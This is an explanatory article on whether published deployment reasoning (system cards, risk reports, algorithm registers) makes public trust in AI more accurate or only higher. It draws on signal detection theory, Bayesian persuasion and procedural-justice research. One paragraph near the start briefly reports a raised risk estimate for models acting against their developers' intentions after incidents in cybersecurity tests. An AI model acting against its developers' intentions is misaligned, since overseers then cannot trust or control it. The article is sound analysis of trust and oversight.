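# Does Explaining Why AI Is Deployed Make Public Trust More Accurate, or Only Higher?

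## What is deployment reasoning, and what is calibrated trust?

Deployment reasoning is the set of reasons and supporting evidence that a company or public body (the deployer) publishes for putting an AI system into use, restricting it or holding it back. Trust is calibrated when people trust systems and deployers as much as they deserve. AI companies now publish long documents when they release a model, and some governments publish shorter ones when an office starts using an automated tool. These publications might help people trust sound systems and distrust unsound ones, or they might only make people trust all systems more. Most experiments cannot distinguish these two effects because they measure how much people trust a system but not whether that trust is deserved.

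To distinguish the terms, suppose a city adopts an AI tool that screens housing benefit claims by giving each one a risk score. The city pays low-scoring claims at once, and a caseworker reviews the others by hand before the city pays anything on them. Claimants, caseworkers and the residents who fund the scheme have some reason to ask whether the tool works well.

### Forms of deployment reasoning

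A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran before release and what it concluded from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one language model. It explains the split release in one sentence. The model was powerful, so the general public would get Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners would get Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards. About 300 pages of tests and discussion follow. They also explain a narrower restriction, in which software filters on Fable 5 react to requests for help building frontier AI models. Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it says it is unsure how severe this danger is.

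The reasons can include bad news for the deployer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests but still released the models.

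In a risk report, a company assesses the overall danger from its models as of the publication date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires these reports to cover how the models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the company's precautions fit together. They must also explain the company's reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying the models. Anthropic issued its first report under version 3 of the policy in February 2026. The August report was 186 pages long, and in it the company disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

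*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy provides for outside reviewers but also allows redactions. Deployment reasoning in general has much the same weakness, since the organisation that wants to deploy usually also picks the evidence.

An algorithm register is a public list in which a government body records the automated tools it uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened early ones in 2020. An entry can be as short as a page. The city in the example might write that claimants had been waiting nine weeks for a decision, that a trial of the tool cut this to three, and that the tool wrongly held up 4 honest claims in every 100, compared with 6 when caseworkers worked alone. If the city listed only the tool's name and supplier, the entry would not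 be deployment reasoning, because it would give no reasons for using the tool.

### Labels and explanations of single decisions

Deployment reasoning is easily confused with two other kinds of disclosure. The first is a label, such as "An automated system assisted in the review of this claim." A claimant who reads this in a letter learns only that AI was involved somewhere. The second is an explanation of a single output, such as "We held your claim because the rent you declared differs from the rent on your lease." She can check this against her own papers and correct a mistake, but she still does not know why the city uses the tool or how often the tool is wrong. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, also lists notices that AI is involved separately from explanations of a recommendation. He points out that users rarely observe a system's data, objectives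 or pattern of errors directly, so they have to judge from signals like these.

A deployment can be bad even when a single decision is explained well. The rent on the lease may really have differed, but the tool may also delay honest claims from frequent movers at three times the usual rate. A claimant couldn't see this from her letter; it would show up only in figures for all claims, which are the sort of evidence that belongs in deployment reasoning.

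A statement needs more than the form of a reason to count as deployment reasoning. "The city uses automated screening because claims need to be screened" contains a "because" but doesn't explain why the city automated the screening. Psychologists call this a placebic explanation. It matters here because people might respond to the mere presence of a reason, which would let a deployer raise trust without giving any information.

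### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance, acceptance and legitimacy

Trustworthiness is how far a system or deployer merits trust, whatever people believe about it. The benefits tool is trustworthy if it seldom delays honest claims, catches most false ones and does both equally well across groups. The city can be judged by Pippa Norris's standard in *Trust in Government Redux* (2022): a public institution merits trust to the extent that it shows competency, integrity and impartiality. A city that ran an accurate tool only on claims from its poorer districts could be competent without being impartial.

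Trust is an attitude, which psychologists commonly define as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what another party does. A claimant who sends the city her bank statements without much worry trusts the city in this sense. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) stresses that people infer trustworthiness from limited cues. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot make people trust it. People may therefore trust a system more or less than it deserves.

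Some philosophers object that people can't trust a machine, because trust involves expecting good will. They say people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that people do treat AI as something they can trust. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The objection applies less to the deployer, because it is made up of people who can be honest or dishonest about their reasons. It still matters in each case whether someone trusts the tool or the city, since a claimant may think the tool is accurate but suspect that the city bought it to cut spending on benefits.

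Reliance is acting on a system's output. A caseworker who turns down a claim because the tool gave it a high score is relying on the tool, even if she says in a staff survey that she doesn't trust it. Everett and colleagues report gaps between stated trust and reliance in both directions. Some people say they trust a system but do not use it. In a cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Survey answers about trust are therefore weak evidence of what people will do.

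Acceptance means going along with a decision or an arrangement. The claimant accepts the city's decision if she does not appeal, but she may do so only because appeals take months and her rent is due on Friday. Irlenbusch warns against inferring calibration from use or acceptance alone, without evidence of whether the system is trustworthy. Refusal does not always reflect a mistake about the system's quality, either. A resident might grant that the tool makes fewer errors than caseworkers and still hold that a person should decide whether a family gets help with its rent.

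Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and that they ought to accept its decisions. People can hold this belief even when their trust is low. A resident may think the tool was a poor purchase and vote against the council next time, but still accept that the council had the right to buy it. Or she may think the tool works well but that officials had no right to adopt it without a public vote.

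The trust level is how much people trust on average. It can't show whether their trust is calibrated, because it includes no information about what they are trusting. If a second city has bought a much worse tool, and residents trust the good tool more than the bad one, they show discrimination, in the statistical sense of telling things apart. Irlenbusch takes up a stricter idea from earlier work, that trust should depend causally on actual trustworthiness. A resident who trusts every public office she deals with doesn't meet this standard, because she is right about the well-run city only by luck.

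### Norris's four combinations

Norris, a political scientist at Harvard, built a typology around this difference. In *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), she compares people's trust in an institution with indicators of how well it performs. Her four labels apply to the city and its tool as follows.

| | The city and its tool merit trust | The city and its tool do not merit trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Residents trust them** | Skeptical trust: residents know the city's record and support a tool that works | Credulous trust: residents support a tool that holds up many honest claims |
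| **Residents do not trust them** | Cynical mistrust: residents reject a tool that works because they suspect anything the city does | Skeptical mistrust: residents know about the wrongful delays and oppose the tool |

In "skeptical trust", Norris uses "skeptical" to describe how a person reaches a judgement, which is by making an informed prediction from past performance and from the safeguards against dishonesty. *Pagiriamasis žodis skepticizmui* (Kanapka, 2024) summarises her account by saying that skeptics notice new information, compare it with what they already have and can give a logical ground for trusting or not. Skeptical trust therefore requires more than being right. The resident who trusts every office would land in the top left cell if one looked only at her answer and the city's record, even though she has never checked anything.

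Stoker, Jennings and Norris used "compliant trust" instead of "credulous trust" in an earlier version of the typology, in *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?* They argued that low trust is a crisis only when it is misplaced, and that misplaced high trust is a crisis too. Their example was President Trump in his first term. The *Washington Post* had counted more than 12,000 false or misleading claims by him, yet three-quarters of Republicans in a poll still believed he was honest and trustworthy. The count was public, so publishing a record does not by itself lead people to use it, at least where party loyalty is strong.

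The word "credulous" has also drawn criticism. Norris found that trust followed the quality of government in open societies but not in closed ones. *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), a review of Norris's book of the same title, objects that people under a state-controlled press can hardly be called gullible for accepting the only information they have. The same objection applies to the city. If its register entry is misleading and nobody else has examined the tool, a resident who believes the entry has made an error but may not have been careless. A second source would have helped her much more than better reasoning.

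### Procedural justice, algorithm aversion and automation bias

Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, not the fairness of the result. Psychologists have found that people accept a decision more readily, even one that goes against them, when they think the process was fair. They call this the fair process effect. If published reasons make the process look fair, they should therefore make refused claimants less inclined to protest and more inclined to see the council as legitimate, even if the tool is inaccurate.

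Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than a human. In other experiments, people have preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, so the aversion depends on the setting. Where it occurs, residents who read that the city's tool wrongly holds up 4 in 100 honest claims could turn against it, even though caseworkers had wrongly held up 6. Disclosure would then have produced cynical mistrust that the tool's record doesn't justify.

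Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss problems it fails to flag. In the city, it mainly affects the caseworker, who may stop checking claims carefully once the tool has scored them. A persuasive published argument for the tool could make this worse by giving her more reason to defer to it. A list of the kinds of claim the tool tends to get wrong might help, if she reads it and has time to act on it.

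### Two hopes for disclosure

Some supporters of disclosure hope it will persuade people to accept useful systems. Everett and colleagues describe computer scientists who try to build AI that people will trust, so that people will use it. This aim is respectable. If the tool does cut the wait from nine weeks to three, and residents force the city to drop it because they dislike algorithms in general, claimants will wait six weeks longer for their rent money.

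Others hope that disclosure will let people judge for themselves. Norris describes accountability as having two parts, giving reasons and imposing sanctions for failure. A resident who can read the city's reasons can look for gaps in them, take the figures to someone who understands statistics, and hold the council to what it wrote. If the tool is bad, disclosure succeeds in this sense when it lowers trust. But according to Irlenbusch, information improves calibration only when it helps people distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones, understand their limits, compare them with human judgement or see when to contest a decision.

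The hopes for acceptance and independent judgement can be compatible when a tool is good, since residents who examine the reasons carefully may accept it. They conflict when the tool is bad, because a register entry persuasive enough to win acceptance would prevent residents from judging the tool independently. Acceptance figures are not always enough to tell whether people used their own judgement or were simply persuaded. In a large field experiment that Irlenbusch reviews, consent notices that gave people more transparency and control led them to allow more use of their data. They may have understood the consequences better, or the appearance of control may have reassured them. The number of permissions they granted is consistent with both explanations.

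## How can calibrated trust be told apart from higher trust?

To find out whether a disclosure has improved people's judgement, a researcher has to measure their trust in bad deployments as well as good ones. If trust rises for the good ones and falls for the bad ones, their judgement has improved, even if average trust hardly changes.

### Calibration and resolution

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe overtrust, which exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust, which falls short of it, as two failures of calibration. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of distrust, some paper mill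 operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose five cities use benefits tools that handle 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 of every 100 claims correctly. One resident expects 70 from each tool. She is right on average but has no resolution, because she trusts the worst tool as much as the best. Another resident expects 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. He underestimates every tool by 20 but ranks them correctly. Telling him to add 20 to each estimate would fix his calibration, but changing all of her estimates by the same amount would not help her.

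Lee and See also describe the specificity of trust. A caseworker whose trust has high functional specificity might accept the tool's scores for salaried tenants but check its scores for people with irregular incomes, because she knows the tool handles them badly. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it changes when the supplier updates the tool. If the city publishes only one overall accuracy figure, she gets little help in judging how well the tool works for different groups of tenants or after an update.

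People who trust a lot can also be good at judging what deserves trust, so a high level of trust is not evidence of carelessness. Lee and See cite research in which people with a high propensity to trust predicted others' trustworthiness better than people with a low propensity. In one condition of an experiment on automation, participants who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the machine's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

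### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people decide whether a faint stimulus is present. The theory measures people's general readiness to say yes separately from their ability to tell two things apart. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people advised by an AI system, counting following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm.

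The same scheme works for deployments. The hit rate, H, is the share of sound deployments that people trust. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of unsound deployments that people trust. Sensitivity, written d′, measures discrimination:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. If people trust sound and unsound deployments equally often, d′ is zero, whatever their overall level of trust.

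The response criterion, c, measures how much persuading people need before they trust anything:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means people trust readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to trust. Both formulas assume that people's impressions of sound and unsound deployments follow normal curves with equal spread, which will be only roughly true.

Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to its advice 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people had only a slight ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to take either. An average trust score would have combined these two problems.

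### An example with 100 deployments

Suppose public bodies make 100 deployments, 70 sound and 30 unsound. With no disclosure, people trust half of each kind. They are right about 50 deployments, made up of the 35 sound ones they trust and the 15 unsound ones they don't.

Suppose disclosure A is a reassuring statement that reads the same for every deployment, and it raises trust to 80% for both sound and unsound deployments. Disclosure B is a set of test results that people can understand, and it leads them to trust 80% of the sound deployments and 20% of the unsound ones.

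| | No disclosure | Disclosure A | Disclosure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in sound deployments | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Trust in unsound deployments | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.84 | 0 |
| **If 70 of 100 are sound:** average trust | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Correct judgements | 50 | 62 | 80 |
| **If 30 of 100 are sound:** average trust | 50% | 80% | 38% |
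| Correct judgements | 50 | 38 | 80 |

A study that measured only average trust would rank A above B, because average trust is 80% for A and 62% for B. But people who read A make 62 correct judgements, trusting 56 sound deployments and distrusting 6 unsound ones, while people who read B make 80, trusting 56 sound deployments and distrusting 24 unsound ones.

Disclosure A improves accuracy here, from 50 correct judgments to 62. When most deployments are sound and people trust only half of them, almost anything that raises trust will correct more mistakes than it causes. Anyone who trusted all 100 without reading any disclosure would get 70 right. Berger and colleagues found a real case in a study of fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Participants were poor at telling the AI's good advice from its bad, but they would have done much better by taking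 more of it.

The improvement depends on the mix of deployments. If only 30 of the 100 are sound, Disclosure A reduces the number of correct judgements from 50 to 38, while B still produces 80. People who read A have not learned which deployments to trust, so their judgements become less accurate when fewer deployments are sound.

Discrimination does not settle how much people ought to trust, either, because mistakes can have different costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work tests that involve AI, treats over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. In the standard theory, a person should trust a deployment when the evidence favours soundness by more than this ratio:

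(unsound deployments ÷ sound deployments) × (cost of trusting an unsound one ÷ cost of distrusting a sound one)

No single level of trust is the right target, because the best level depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 70 of 100 deployments are sound and readers can tell sound from unsound as well as they did with Disclosure B (d′ = 1.68). If both errors do equal harm, the best policy is to trust about 91% of the sound deployments and 37% of the unsound ones, which gives 83 correct judgements and average trust of 75%. If trusting an unsound deployment does five times as much harm as distrusting a sound one, the best policy for the same readers is to trust about 65% of the sound deployments and 10% of the unsound ones, and average trust drops to 49%.

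If a participant judges only five sound deployments and trusts them all, her hit rate is 100% and z is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this problem with small samples by adding half a hit to the count and one to the number of deployments, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6. They do the same for false alarms.

### What disclosure can do to a rational reader's beliefs

A Bayesian revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Her belief before seeing new evidence is her prior, and her belief afterwards is her posterior. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) builds its analysis on the rule that the expected posterior equals the prior. Evidence can change a Bayesian's belief a lot, but before she sees it, she can't expect it to raise or lower her belief on average.

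Take a resident who believes, correctly, that 70% of deployments are sound. She is about to read a test result that comes out favourable for 80% of sound deployments and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 100 deployments, 62 will get a favourable result (56 sound and 6 unsound). If she sees one, her belief that the deployment is sound rises to 56/62, or about 90%. The other 38 will get an unfavourable result (14 sound and 24 unsound), and her belief then falls to 14/38, or about 37%. The average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is her prior:

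0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 ≈ 0.70

The possible rises and falls in a rational reader's belief have to cancel on average. If every possible result would raise her belief from 70% to 80%, she would know this before reading, so she should already believe 80% and would learn nothing from the result. A disclosure can therefore raise her trust only if a different version could have lowered it. For example, a lower risk estimate from Anthropic can raise her trust only if Anthropic might also have raised the estimate, as it has done.

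Honest disclosure can still raise average trust if people started out too pessimistic. Suppose residents believe that only 50% of deployments are sound, when 70% are. A favourable result moves their belief to 80% and an unfavourable one moves it to 20%. They expect each result half the time, so they expect their average belief to stay at 50%. But 62% of results are favourable, so average belief rises to 0.62 × 80% + 0.38 × 20%, or about 57%. If only 30% of deployments were sound, 38% of results would be favourable and average belief would fall to about 43%. A rise in trust after disclosure could be a correction or a mistake, and the researcher has to know the true share of sound deployments to tell which.

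The rule limits average belief but not average behaviour. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, she acquits everyone. The prosecutor may choose which investigation to run but must report the full outcome truthfully. He picks one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, but she still convicts all 60 because an incriminating result makes guilt 50% likely.

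Her average belief in guilt remains 30%, while convictions rise from 0 to 60. She was right in 70 cases when she acquitted everyone, and she is still right in 70 (30 guilty people convicted and 40 innocent people acquitted). A deployer that only needs residents to stop objecting, and can choose which tests to run, is in a similar position to the prosecutor. Researchers should therefore count correct decisions too, since better discrimination does not always produce more of them.

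### Requirements for a valid test

Disclosures A and B both raise trust in sound deployments from 50% to 80%, so a researcher who tested them on only one sound deployment would find no difference. A valid test needs deployments whose quality is known and varies. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, sets the same requirement for studies of AI explanations, and calls a finding of higher trust "meaningless" if nobody knows how trustworthy the system was. Researchers can create a difference in quality, for example by adding random noise to one of two identical classifiers.

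Researchers also have to vary quality independently of the kind of disclosure, so that each kind appears with both sound and unsound deployments. If only well-run cities published test results, residents' higher trust in those cities could come from the results or from the good service. Honest test results for a bad tool will contain bad figures, but the researcher still decides at random who gets test results and who gets nothing. The effect on discrimination is then the change in trust for sound deployments minus the change for unsound ones. This is 30 − (−30), or 60 percentage points, for Disclosure B and 30 − 30, or zero, for Disclosure A.

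A third group should read a placebo explanation that matches the real disclosure in length, tone and layout but contains no evidence, so researchers can separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of its presentation. The hotel-review study included a similar condition, which paired the AI's verdict with a random heatmap.

Participants also need something to lose. Miller asks researchers to give people a task with a measurable outcome, a risk they know about and a real choice whether to rely on the system. In one design he recommends, participants get to know two systems of different quality, with or without explanations, and then choose which will handle each new task without seeing either system's answers. In another, each participant sees one system and chooses between using it and doing the task alone. A study of the benefits tool could give participants £5, let them assign imaginary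 claims to the tool or to caseworkers, and deduct 50 pence for each honest claim that their choice delays.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing people's choices. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to predict which university students would drop out, with help from an AI that was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. Participants' stated trust correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the AI (r = 0.25), so either measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, compared several ways of presenting rain forecasts and loan predictions. People who saw randomised outcomes gave the lowest trust ratings. Ratings for the other methods did not differ significantly, but behaviour did, including in the loan experiment, where participants won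 or lost up to 10 cents per decision.

Behavioural measures can mislead as well. In Nizri and colleagues' experiments, participants followed the predictions most closely when the researchers adjusted the displayed probabilities to offset people's misjudgement of them. A true 80% might appear as 90%, because people tend to treat 90% as lower than it is. But the researchers did not test whether participants relied on the right predictions. Irlenbusch reviews an experiment in which participants delegated moral choices to an AI more often than to another person, apparently to shift responsibility. A caseworker might follow the benefits tool for the same reason, without thinking it accurate.

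Few studies measure reliance on good and bad advice separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies. It excluded papers for several reasons, including a lack of human participants, but some of the excluded studies recorded only overall accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. None of these measures shows whether people followed the AI when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong. Even in the final set, 20 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI.

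Better scoring alone also can't show why a person agreed with correct advice. She may have judged the advice well or reached the same answer independently. Researchers often address this by asking for her own answer first, then counting only the cases where it differs from the AI's. But Spillner and colleagues found that people who had to answer first accepted wrong advice more often than people who saw the advice immediately, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the reliance being measured, so the results might not apply to an office where caseworkers see the score immediately.

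### Finding a benchmark for a deployer

A researcher needs a list of right answers to score trust in a classifier. Spillner and colleagues had records of which students graduated, so they knew which predictions were wrong. No comparable list exists for decisions to deploy. The city adopts its tool once, and nobody sees how the same year would have gone without it. A careful decision can turn out badly through bad luck. People who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether the deployment was sound, because some care more about delays to honest claimants and others about fraud.

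The deployer's character is even harder to score. Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone developed it), which roughly correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in a person. An auditor can measure the benefits tool's performance by counting wrongful delays. To judge the city's integrity, she would need to know whether officials ran other trials and left them out of the register. The city might have wanted to pay people sooner or to spend less on them, and the same tool could serve both purposes.

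A tool's accuracy is an incomplete benchmark for trust in the organisation that deploys it, and people may care more about that organisation than about the tool. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven people who work on AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, mostly as job applicants. They concluded that the other people involved influenced trust in a system more than its features did. Fourteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but Irlenbusch also notes that applicants and borrowers judge a system partly by the organisation that uses it.

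Researchers can get around this problem by inventing the deployers. They can describe fictional cities, decide which ones hid a failed trial, and check whether readers trust those cities less. This gives them an exact benchmark. But participants have no history with fictional cities and no party loyalties towards them, and in a real town these might affect trust more than any document.

Another way is to have experts rate real deployments, but their mistakes distort the measurement. Suppose they classify 80% of sound deployments and 80% of unsound ones correctly, and people who read Disclosure B trust 80% and 20% as before. If the experts' errors are unrelated to the readers', people will appear to trust 74% of the deployments that experts call sound and 42% of those they call unsound. The measured d′ will be about 0.85, half the true value of 1.68. Expert ratings can also make trust look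 more accurate than it is. If experts and residents both rely on the city's own account, a misleading account will mislead both groups, and their agreement will look like good judgement. The experts therefore need evidence that the deployer did not select.

Comparing similar deployments requires only a judgment about which is more trustworthy, not a score for each. If two cities use the same tool for the same purpose, but one sends every high-risk claim to a caseworker while the other rejects those claims automatically, most experts could agree on which deployment is safer for honest claimants. Residents who trust the safer city more are correctly distinguishing between the two on that point. The comparison cannot show whether they trust either city too much.

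## Does a fair process lead people to trust the right authorities?

People can rarely compare two authorities' records, but they usually know how an authority has treated them. A benefits claimant may not know how many honest claims the city's tool delays, but she knows whether the caseworker listened to her. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who think a process was fair view both the decision and whoever made it more favorably, which is called the fair process effect. Fair treatment is therefore a good way to raise trust. It makes trust more accurate only if the authorities that seem fair really are fair and also make sounder decisions. Far fewer studies have tested whether they do.

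### Process control and decision control

MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, traces the research back to the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker. They asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of settling them, leaving out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" that might have identified a familiar legal system. A strong majority thought the fairest method was the adversarial procedure, in which an advocate for each side presents its case and a third party decides. Later studies found the same preference in European countries where the court leads the investigation.

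Thibaut and Walker explained these preferences by distinguishing two kinds of control. Decision control is the power to shape the outcome directly. Process control is the power to influence which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. Two people who bargain with each other keep both. In an adversarial trial, they give up only decision control. When one official both investigates and decides, they give up both. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued process control because someone who has to let a third party decide can at least improve her chances by presenting her own case.

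Thibaut and Walker's experiments also showed that the procedure people find fairest isn't always the one that best informs the decision-maker. The researchers had written the facts of the simulated cases, so they could check which ones came out. Advocates presented a more biased selection of facts than a neutral investigator did. The researchers recommended investigators for disputes about what is true and advocates for disputes between competing interests. The dispute over whether the city's benefits tool makes too many mistakes is mostly about what is true, so residents might prefer a public hearing even if an audit would tell the council more.

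In the late 1980s the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation, which MacCoun calls the dominant one. People depend on groups that could also exploit or exclude them, so they look for signs of where they stand. They notice whether an authority is neutral, seems to have trustworthy motives, and treats them with dignity. On this account, having a voice matters because it shows people that the authority takes them seriously, even if what they say changes nothing. The evidence includes a survey of union members in which fair treatment generally went with willingness to accept a supervisor's decision, except among people who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society.

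Lind later worked with Kees van den Bos on the idea that people who don't know whether they can trust an authority use the fairness of its procedures to guess. In their experiments, having a voice made less difference when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. Guessing from procedures is sensible, but its accuracy depends on how well fair treatment predicts trustworthiness.

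### Evidence from courts

In the 1980s New Jersey began sending car-accident suits worth up to $15,000 to informal, non-binding arbitration hearings. The state wanted to relieve its crowded courts, but cases took longer. Few of these suits had gone to trial before, so the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% to 45% of cases. Litigants most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, and they rated this above winning or keeping costs down.

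Lind and colleagues then studied arbitration in federal courts in nine states, where litigants could reject the award. Acceptance was more closely tied to how fair litigants thought the procedure was (a standardised path coefficient of .47) than to the size of the award (.20). The .47 means that acceptance rises by about half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of perceived fairness, with the award held constant. These litigants had money at stake, so the result is stronger evidence than a survey about attitudes. It doesn't show whether they accepted the right awards, because accepting a bad award after a courteous hearing raises the coefficient as much as accepting a good one.

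The link is also weaker for some kinds of behaviour. When Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts, fair treatment predicted acceptance of the outcome (coefficient .32) more strongly than compliance (.06). They suggested that people may comply because they fear force or punishment.

All of these people had been through the procedure themselves, whereas a resident who reads a register entry has only the city's account of how it made its decision. Jeffery Mondak tested something closer to this by telling some people that the US Supreme Court was scrupulous in its procedures, and he found no effect on its perceived legitimacy. MacCoun considers this weak evidence about fair procedure, because Mondak couldn't change how the Court behaved. But published reasons also describe a process, so Mondak's result is a reason not to assume that they work as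 well as a hearing.

### Voice without influence

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested whether people value having a say even when it can't affect the decision. Students did a work task, and the experimenter set their workload. One group had no say. A second group heard a tentative plan for a demanding schedule, gave their opinions, and then got an easier schedule. The experimenter told a third group that his decision was final, invited their comments anyway, and then repeated the decision.

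The students who had changed the schedule gave the highest fairness ratings, so students could partly tell real influence from being invited to speak without any. But the third group still rated the procedure as fairer than the students with no say did. They also felt they had more control, although they didn't and the experimenter had told them so in advance.

In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) studied what people expect when they get a say in a decision. They asked 129 students to list uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the more creative half. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win, while others wrote about their hometowns. Only half could win, so letting everyone argue couldn't improve everyone's chances. Those who had argued for their ideas were still more confident of winning, by about half a point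 on a standardised scale.

They also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 out of 8 compared with 6.48. Their higher expectations of winning did not explain this, since those expectations were almost unrelated to how fair they thought the procedure was (r = 0.035). As Lind and Tyler would predict, feeling valued explained part of the difference in a second experiment with 355 people, but only in comparison with participants who were told they were losing a chance people normally got.

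In the first experiment, the experimenters picked the winners at random and never graded the work. Students who had made a case for themselves rated the evaluation higher than those who hadn't, even though it was equally bogus for both groups.

### Police conduct and citizens' ratings in Schenectady

Laboratory deceptions might be unusual, so it matters whether people outside the laboratory can tell how fairly an authority treats them. For *Mirage of Police Reform*, Worden and McLean (2017) surveyed people who had recently dealt with the police in Schenectady and Syracuse, New York. In Schenectady, the only city to supply recordings, they compared people's accounts with recordings of the same encounters from cameras in patrol cars and microphones on officers.

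Two trained observers independently coded each of 539 encounters, and the analysis used the 411 in which both could identify the citizen who had answered the survey. The observers noted, for example, whether the officer asked what had happened, listened, spoke politely, explained decisions and showed concern. They scored unfair conduct, such as interrupting, sarcasm or insults, separately because an officer can explain an arrest carefully and still be rude. The average encounter scored about 7 for fairness, where the highest score was 15, and 0.7 for unfairness, where the highest was 12.5. The observers agreed with each other reasonably well.

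Citizens' ratings of how fair the police had been were only weakly correlated with the officers' conduct (.14 for fair conduct and −.31 for unfair conduct). Together, the two conduct scores explained at most 12% of the variation in the ratings. Once Worden and McLean also accounted for the situation, the citizen's background and what the officers did, fair conduct had no statistically reliable effect on the ratings.

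Worden and McLean reject the explanation that unfair conduct weighs more because people remember bad experiences better than good ones, since citizens mostly erred by rating officers as fairer than the observers did. In more than 40% of encounters, the observers saw low or moderate fairness while the citizen reported high or very high fairness. The opposite mismatch occurred in 7%. Even when the observers scored an officer's fairness as low, half of the citizens rated it very high. Because so many people gave top marks to mediocre conduct, better conduct could raise the ratings only a little, but rudeness could still lower them.

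People who had been arrested rated officers less generously, and their ratings followed the officers' conduct more closely. A search of the person lowered ratings by about 4.6 points and a search of the car by about 6, while each extra point of unfair conduct lowered them by less than one. Most of the drop from a personal search disappeared if the citizen had consented to it. Citizens thus seem to have reacted more to what the police did than to how polite they were.

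Two of the recorded cases show how far the observers' judgements could differ from those of the people the police dealt with. In one, officers arrested a woman who had hit her former partner while holding her child. They explained the law, let her change her clothes and looked for a way to charge him too. The observers gave the officers 11 for fairness and 0 for unfairness, but she rated them very badly. In the other, an officer shouted at a man who was drinking in the street, handcuffed and frisked him, and poured out his drink. The observers scored the encounter 4.5 for fairness and 5.5 for unfairness, but the man gave the police high ratings.

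The woman may have been judging the arrest rather than misjudging the officers' manners, since she had told them she was defending herself. If the arrest was wrong, she had a good reason to distrust the police, one that the observers' scales could not measure. Fourteen citizens in the study gave low ratings to officers who had behaved fairly by the observers' standards. Thirteen of them explained why they were dissatisfied, and the most common reason, given by five, was the outcome.

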